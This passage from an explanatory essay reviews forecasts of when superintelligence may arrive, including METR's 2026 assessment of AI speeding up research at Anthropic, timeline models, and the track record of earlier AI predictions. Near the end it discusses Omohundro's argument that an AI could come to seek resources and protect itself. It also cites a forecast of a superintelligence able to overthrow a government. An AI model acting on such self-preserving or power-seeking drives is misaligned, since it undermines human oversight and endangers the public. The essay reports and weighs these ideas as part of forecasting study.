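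His argument about bottlenecks is stronger than his argument from Moore's law. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. The returns to research were therefore about 5, far above the level at which growth would accelerate if chips could do the research themselves. Ideas became harder to find, but the improvements were large enough to compensate.

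Tadepalli's model deals with bottlenecks between tasks directly. AI can perform some share of research tasks, people do the rest, and that share rises as AI improves without ever reaching 100%. As AI takes over more tasks, human researchers concentrate on those that remain. If AI did 90% of the tasks at no cost and no task could make up for another, people could put ten times as much effort into the last 10%, so research output could rise at most tenfold. Tadepalli's calculation uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, which raises this ceiling to about 370 times. (This is a different quantity from Whitfill and Wu's σ, which concerns labour and computing power.)

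An explosion in this model requires two things. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and software efficiency must grow quickly enough to supply workers for them. Tadepalli calculates a separate return to research for each, and both have to be above 1:

- For AI's ability to take over tasks, the estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task, by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. This has doubled every four to seven months.
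- For software efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

When Tadepalli drew a random value for each input from its range of uncertainty, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. The model shows that an explosion can begin before AI can do every research task, whereas the Forethought models start from the point when it can. However, the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the probability should be lower if computing power is a serious bottleneck.

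Cunningham and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in September 2026. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual increase had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, though the figure seemed to be rising.

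Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a real acceleration can stop. AI may be especially good at improving parts of the process where a computer can check the result, such as the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already gets half of the possible performance out of the hardware, AI can at most double its speed. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. An acceleration could also be limited to abilities that are useful for writing better algorithms, while AI improved much more slowly at most other work, in which case the resulting system would not be a superintelligence.

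### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, forecasters had to estimate the speed-up from surveys and public benchmarks. In November 2026, METR published the result of a much closer study of one company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

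METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

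METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

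Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that there was one sudden jump and no lasting change in speed, though Mowshowitz adds that anyone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

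### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

In Cotra's calculation, models improve through both better software and more training compute. If faster software progress alone doubled the overall rate of improvement, software progress must have become perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and that σ is 1, so research output grows with the square root of labour, and labour must have risen about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 times because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. She compares the result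 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. Her answer is very sensitive to her assumptions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. With a labour share of 0.7 instead of 0.5, her range before the last adjustment would be about 3 to 5 times.

### Which models the assessment supports

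METR's result is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck objection. With the weights used in the table of elasticities, σ = 0.5 allows research output to double at most, so σ would have to be higher if extra labour really made software progress 2.5 times as fast. METR also considers a speed-up of 1.3 times plausible, which would be compatible with σ = 0.5. The result also favours models in which partial automation already matters, such as Davidson's and Tadepalli's, over those that begin only when AI can do all of the research. Progress had apparently doubled in speed even though METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

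METR's result is much weaker evidence that r is above 1. Growth can speed up a great deal even when r is too low for an explosion, because companies keep adding chips. Suppose a company's chips multiply as quickly as its research staff used to, and AI takes over all the research. If r is below 1, the growth equation implies that progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − r) times its old speed. This is twice as fast if r is 0.5, and five times as fast if r is 0.8. Someone who saw only that the speed of progress had doubled could not tell whether it was about to level off or keep rising. Forecasters who infer an early arrival date for superintelligence from METR's result are assuming that progress will keep accelerating.

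The assessment is also consistent with a growth spurt, since it concerns well-specified tasks, where AI has the clearest advantage. It casts some doubt on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each point on the index makes research only 9% more productive. They based that estimate on what engineers had reported before METR published, and said the figure was rising. If it has since passed 15%, their model would predict that the acceleration can sustain itself.

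The most useful missing number is how fast software efficiency is growing inside the leading companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not allow METR to publish them.

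## Estimating when superintelligence would arrive

The returns to research, r, determine whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does the research, but not when AI will be able to do it. To give a date, a forecaster also has to choose a milestone and estimate how far away it is and how fast AI is approaching it.

People who give dates often have different milestones in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several, including the first AI with particular abilities, the first effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Many forecasts in 2026 use three milestones from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*:

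- Automated Coder (AC): AI that a leading company values so much for coding that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

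A superintelligence greatly exceeds those experts, so strictly speaking it would come after TED-AI. Many writers treat the two arrivals as one event because they expect little time between them.

### Base rates

The simplest method is to use a base rate from a reference class, which is a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one. It requires no measurements of what AI can do. The cases might be other ambitious research goals, or the years in which AI researchers have already tried and failed. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors are one example.

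Under Laplace's rule of succession, for example, something that has failed to happen in *n* years of trying has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next year. AI became a research field in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it had gone about 70 years without producing superintelligence. The rule then gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for 2027 and 10/81, or 12%, for the ten years from 2027 to 2036.

Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a goal like this. A forecaster who thinks the first-year chance was 1 in 300 can replace the 2 in the rule's denominator with 300. The chance for 2027 then falls to 1/370, or 0.3%, and the chance for the next ten years to 2.6%. The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each doubling of research effort is one attempt, and effort has doubled 20 times and will double 5 more times in the next ten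 years (illustrative figures), the chance of success in those ten years under Laplace's rule is 5/26, or 19%.

So the method's estimate ranges from 3% to 19% before anyone has looked at an AI system. It would have been the same if AI had not proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The method is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but there is now a lot of other evidence.

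### Comparison with the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is the best-known example of a method that starts from the human brain. The brain shows that a finite amount of computation is enough for human-level thought. A forecaster estimates that amount, works out how much computation it would take to train an artificial network of similar power, and then predicts when a developer could afford it.

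Suppose, for illustration, that training a superintelligence would take 10^30 operations, that the largest training run so far used 10^26, and that the largest run grows fourfold each year. The gap is a factor of 10,000, which takes 6.6 years to close. Each further factor of ten in the requirement adds 1.7 years, so if the requirement is uncertain by a factor of a million, the date is uncertain by ten years.

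This method assumes that computing power is the main obstacle, and that developers will know how to use it once they have it. Forecasters could use it when no AI was close enough to human researchers for a direct comparison. They can now measure how much AI helps with research, and Cotra herself has turned to that evidence. In November 2026, she argued that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

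### Asking experts

Another approach is to ask many researchers when they expect a milestone and combine their answers. This assumes that they know something useful about the date and all understand the question in the same way. Wording can change the answers a lot, as it did in the extinction-risk survey Henry cites, and a question about dates has to define an equally unfamiliar event.

People inside AI companies know about unreleased models, but they also have reasons to be optimistic about their own work. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, tries to define it precisely enough to check, and concludes that it is unlikely to come true.

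Insiders' opinions are still some evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Some do expect it, which should therefore make it seem slightly more likely. Outsiders are not clearly more reliable, since Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that both AI experts and the forecasters with the best records on world events had recently underestimated the pace of AI progress.

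### Extrapolating a trend

Most recent forecasts start from a measured trend, and for several years the most popular one was METR's time horizon. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that it doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

Suppose AI can do tasks today that take a person one hour, and that it could replace human programmers once it can do 2,000-hour tasks, which take a person about a year. Going from one hour to 2,000 takes about 11 doublings, since 2^11 is 2,048. At four months per doubling, that would take 44 months, and at seven months per doubling, 77 months.

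The difference of almost three years comes only from choosing which years of data to trust. The forecaster also has to choose the target and the shape of the curve:

| Target | Shape of the curve | Months if the first doubling takes 4 | Months if the first doubling takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month's work) | Steady doubling | 30 | 52 |
| 2,000 hours (a year's work) | Steady doubling | 44 | 77 |
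| 20,000 hours (ten years' work) | Steady doubling | 57 | 100 |
| 2,000 hours | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 27 | 48 |
| 2,000 hours | Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 74 | 130 |

At the faster pace, changing the target moves the date by 27 months, and changing the shape of the trend moves it by 47. Both choices therefore matter about as much as the data, and the data don't determine either one. The trend might speed up because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few extra skills to manage a two-year one, or because AI helps with the research. It might slow down if companies could no longer afford to buy chips so quickly. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach a target of any length within 40 months.

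Forecasters must also choose what success rate to require. METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate, which few companies would consider reliable enough to replace their programmers. If, for illustration, the horizon at 80% success were a fifth as long, reaching the same target would take 2.3 more doublings, or another 9 to 16 months.

The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and two to three times shorter than on METR's for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which is 17 months of progress at the faster pace and 30 at the slower one. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether an AI researcher's work is more like the easy-to-check tasks or the typical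 work of a company.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts show how much such choices matter. In April 2026, one of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based on data. But the AI Futures Project reports that he also lowered the target from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change was a matter of judgement, and in a steady extrapolation it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

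### The AI Futures Model

A simple extrapolation leaves out AI's effect on the speed of research, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to include. The model combines computing power and software efficiency into one quantity, effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding, and later improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both make software efficiency improve faster, which raises effective compute further. Each author gives a range for every uncertain input, and the model runs many times with values from those ranges.

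To estimate when an AC will arrive, forecasters have to specify how much effective compute it would need. The first version used METR's time horizons for this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described two serious weaknesses in that approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, or even whether it would be finite. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up, which can lead to very different dates. The update therefore added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue.

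Coding uplift is the number of times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every *D* months, then

months until AC = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where U_now is the present uplift and U_AC is the uplift that an AC would provide. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

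The target is clearer than with time horizons, but the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, which averaged 4. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 would delay the AC until April 2030, while an uplift of 4 would bring it forward to September 2027.

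The doubling time is uncertain for the same reason. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed doubled every two months. Adjusting for one unusually strong model lengthens this to about 3.5 months. If employees exaggerate by the same factor each time, much of the growth could still be real, but growing exaggeration would distort the trend. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months partly because two researchers he respects thought progress was slower than the surveys suggested.

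The revenue method fits a curve to the relation between AI capabilities and the leading AI developer's yearly revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extends the curve and offers a guess at how much a company would earn when it first had an AC. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research, so the update gives most weight to uplift.

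The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, since the same person chose the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Their final forecasts for an AC still differed widely:

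| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and Halstead each adjusted the model's estimates without using a formula. Lifland added time because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and because it did not account separately for a shortage of training data. Halstead cut the model's probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because companies might not make AI trustworthy as fast as they made it skilful.

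All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. A prediction of what will actually happen also has to allow for a deliberate slowdown. If a forecast gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by some date, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it by then, the overall chance is 40%.

### The November update

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (METR had attributed perhaps 80% of a doubling in speed to AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They then estimated when an SAR would arrive in several ways:

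| Method | Main assumption | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | Progress continues at its recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | The reports are accurate and the growth is exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Automation does not speed up the trend | Late 2027 |
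| Extend the gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | The gain per point keeps rising in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Better software alone can produce an intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model | The model is right and AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 |

The two methods give dates only two months apart, whether or not the first method allows for uncertainty in its inputs, though that choice changes which method gives the later date.

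The fourth method gives two dates because it uses two starting points. The SAR arrives in December if the speed-ups that staff reported are accurate, and in July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier.

These six results do not independently confirm one another, because most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of its speed-up, and the first method is a simplified version of the last.

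The filtered model gives the earliest date. It keeps only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September, so little remained to be done. With an added requirement of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the surviving runs grew more slowly and reached the SAR later.

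After weighing everything, all the authors thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

The size of the surprise is a reason to be cautious about the model itself, because filtering for runs that fit the new evidence can't correct a mistake that all the runs share. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Suppose, for illustration, that someone was 90% confident in the model in August, and that such a speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. Their confidence should now be 0.036/(0.036 + 0.040), or about 47%.

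Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure, but they called this analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. The December 2025 model had put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. METR's estimate, if correct, suggests that this change went too far.

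### Other forecasts after METR's assessment

Several other people also brought their dates forward or gave high probabilities for the next year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He was impressed by AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research.

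Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year (interview in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year when it is only a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

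*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most detailed case for later dates. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to doubt how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By one model's estimate, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

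Tadepalli also doubts the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Even a 7-fold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade and estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

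That figure is probably too low, as Tadepalli accepts, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the comparison leaves out whatever help it gave. If the two effects multiply, more experiments and an AI contribution of 1.12 would together make progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by 1.4, but it is well below their central estimate of 2. An AI contribution of 1.12 would also fit the AI Futures Model much better, and would remove most of the reason for the November update.

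Google DeepMind's progress is some further evidence that help from AI does not yet decide which company leads the field. Tadepalli had dismissed DeepMind as a contender, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead by using their stronger internal models for research. DeepMind's Gemini 4 models then caught up in public tests, although the company may still be behind on unreleased models.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

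On November 27, Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they mainly disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

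Erdil traces the difference to the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion from better software alone that might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

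They also start from different views of what AI lacks. Kokotajlo expects present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. People with later dates often reply that AI would still have to collect data in fields outside AI research, which takes time however good the researchers are. Tadepalli finds this plausible and notes that METR's assessment can't settle it, because METR studied only AI research. Christiano disagrees, arguing that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with.

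A forecast of superintelligence before 2029 therefore depends on three claims: AI will soon take over AI research, this will set off a large acceleration without many more chips, and the resulting skill will extend to nearly everything else. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, while someone who gives each 60% gets 22%. These figures are illustrative, not Erdil's or Kokotajlo's own, but they show how moderate disagreements about each claim can produce a gap as large as theirs.

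It also explains how Erdil can combine a 20% chance before 2029 with a median of 2040. The median alone does not show this split between a fast path and a slow one. If any step fails, progress depends on slower processes, such as building more data centres and gathering data from the physical world, and superintelligence could arrive a decade or more later.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at those tasks would not help decide between the two forecasts, because a superintelligence could presumably do both. If 2027 passed without full automation of AI research, that would favour Erdil, but only moderately, because Kokotajlo gives that outcome almost even odds. If, for illustration, Kokotajlo gave it 45% and Erdil gave it 90%,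 the outcome would double the odds in Erdil's favour. It would be more informative if AI research were fully automated but progress did not speed up much afterwards, because that would be direct evidence against the feedback loop on which Kokotajlo's forecast depends.

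## How earlier forecasts turned out

Erdil and Kokotajlo will not know for at least a year whose forecast was closer. Many older forecasts can already be checked, and their results are some guide to how far to trust the new ones.

### Four kinds of prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined how people had predicted AI since the 1950s and how well they had done. They sorted the predictions into four types:

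- A timeline gives a date for a milestone. Turing, for example, estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his test of conversation 30% of the time.
- A scenario is a claim about what would follow if some condition were met, such as mass unemployment if someone built a human-level AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy.
- A plan is a claim that a particular method would work, such as building AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
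- "Issues and metastatements" are claims about a whole approach or the whole field, including proofs that something is impossible. Omohundro's argument about AI drives belongs here.

Researchers can check a timeline once its date has passed, a scenario only once its condition comes true, and a plan only once someone tries it. Most claims about what a superintelligence would do are scenarios or metastatements, so almost all the evidence on forecast accuracy comes from timelines.

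### When experts judge well

Research by the psychologist James Shanteau and others suggests that how well experts judge depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can split it into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI may get no such feedback in a whole career. Armstrong and colleagues went through Shanteau's list of task features that affect expert judgement and found that only one, that people expect some errors, clearly favoured predictions of AI timelines.

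They also distinguished work that needs only effort and money, which managers can often schedule, from work that needs a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Their example of the second was solving the Riemann hypothesis. If building AI was like that, they wrote, predicted dates for its arrival would be much less reliable.

They proposed testing unexplained trends by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trends would still hold. Moore's law does well on this test, because it is hard to think of a modern technological society in which computers did not steadily improve. Hanson's growth modes do badly, because the industrial revolution could have started in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had lacked coal, and either change would have altered the pattern he extrapolates.

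### Ninety-five dates

Two researchers working for MIRI collected 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these dates in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), and the 2014 paper summarises the results. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that timeline predictions generally contain little useful information.

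Both papers also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread column in the spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

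Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Researchers working on general AI may have been the most optimistic because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work. The table can't show which group was most accurate, since most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

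People who publish predictions may also differ from most experts. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues also studied five predictions in detail. The earliest was the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence". The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The organisers were among the best-qualified people in the world, and their plan was careful and detailed, but the problems took decades longer than they expected.

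Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, but he wrongly suggested that digital computers were close to their limit. Any sensible test of credentials would have favoured the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, so Armstrong and colleagues concluded that such tests provide only weak evidence.

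In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, a man who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He made no explicit forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three testable predictions from the intuitions behind the argument. One was that AI built from hand-written symbols and rules would not succeed, which proved correct. Another was that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one using standard computers. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge that prediction, but it looks doubtful because the leading systems now run on ordinary digital chips.

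In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made enough predictions about 2009 for others to score him. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. But Kurzweil scored much higher in assessments he had commissioned himself, with 102 out of 108 in one and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised trusting his model, in which computing improves exponentially, more than his own judgement.

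The fifth case was Omohundro's paper on AI drives. Armstrong and colleagues separated a weak claim, that an AI of almost any design could come to seek resources and protect itself, from a strong claim, that it very probably would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain. Their main evidence against the strong claim was that many people turn down powerful careers and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Anyone who makes the strong claim has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. They still found the argument useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. A designer can start from it and then explain why a particular system would behave differently.

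### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

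| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event forecast at 2.3% should happen about one time in 43, so one such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but the outcomes were not independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all the scores at once. If they had been independent, the probability of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 under the experts'. The results are better treated as one large error about the speed of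 AI progress than as four separate errors.

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI because they expected faster progress, but this may reflect hope about their own subject rather than a better understanding of it. The experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast had been $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

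Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favours such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

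### Surveys of AI researchers

The survey of 2,778 researchers that Henry cites was the third in a series. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the three rounds. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines could do every occupation.

| Year of survey | 50% chance of AI doing every task | Years ahead | 50% chance of AI doing every occupation |
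|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same stability in 2019, when a new group of researchers gave 2060. The 2016 forecasts, however, seemed to be later than those in previous surveys, according to AI Impacts' *Some survey results*. One survey from 2012 and 2013 had put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050.

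The wording of the questions affected the forecasts more than the year of the survey did. An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI should become able to do every task and every occupation at nearly the same time, but the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the two milestones 69 years apart. Answers also depended on whether respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, or given years and asked for probabilities. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years ahead, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Both gaps are larger than the 13-year shift between surveys, so the exact year in any of these medians means very little.

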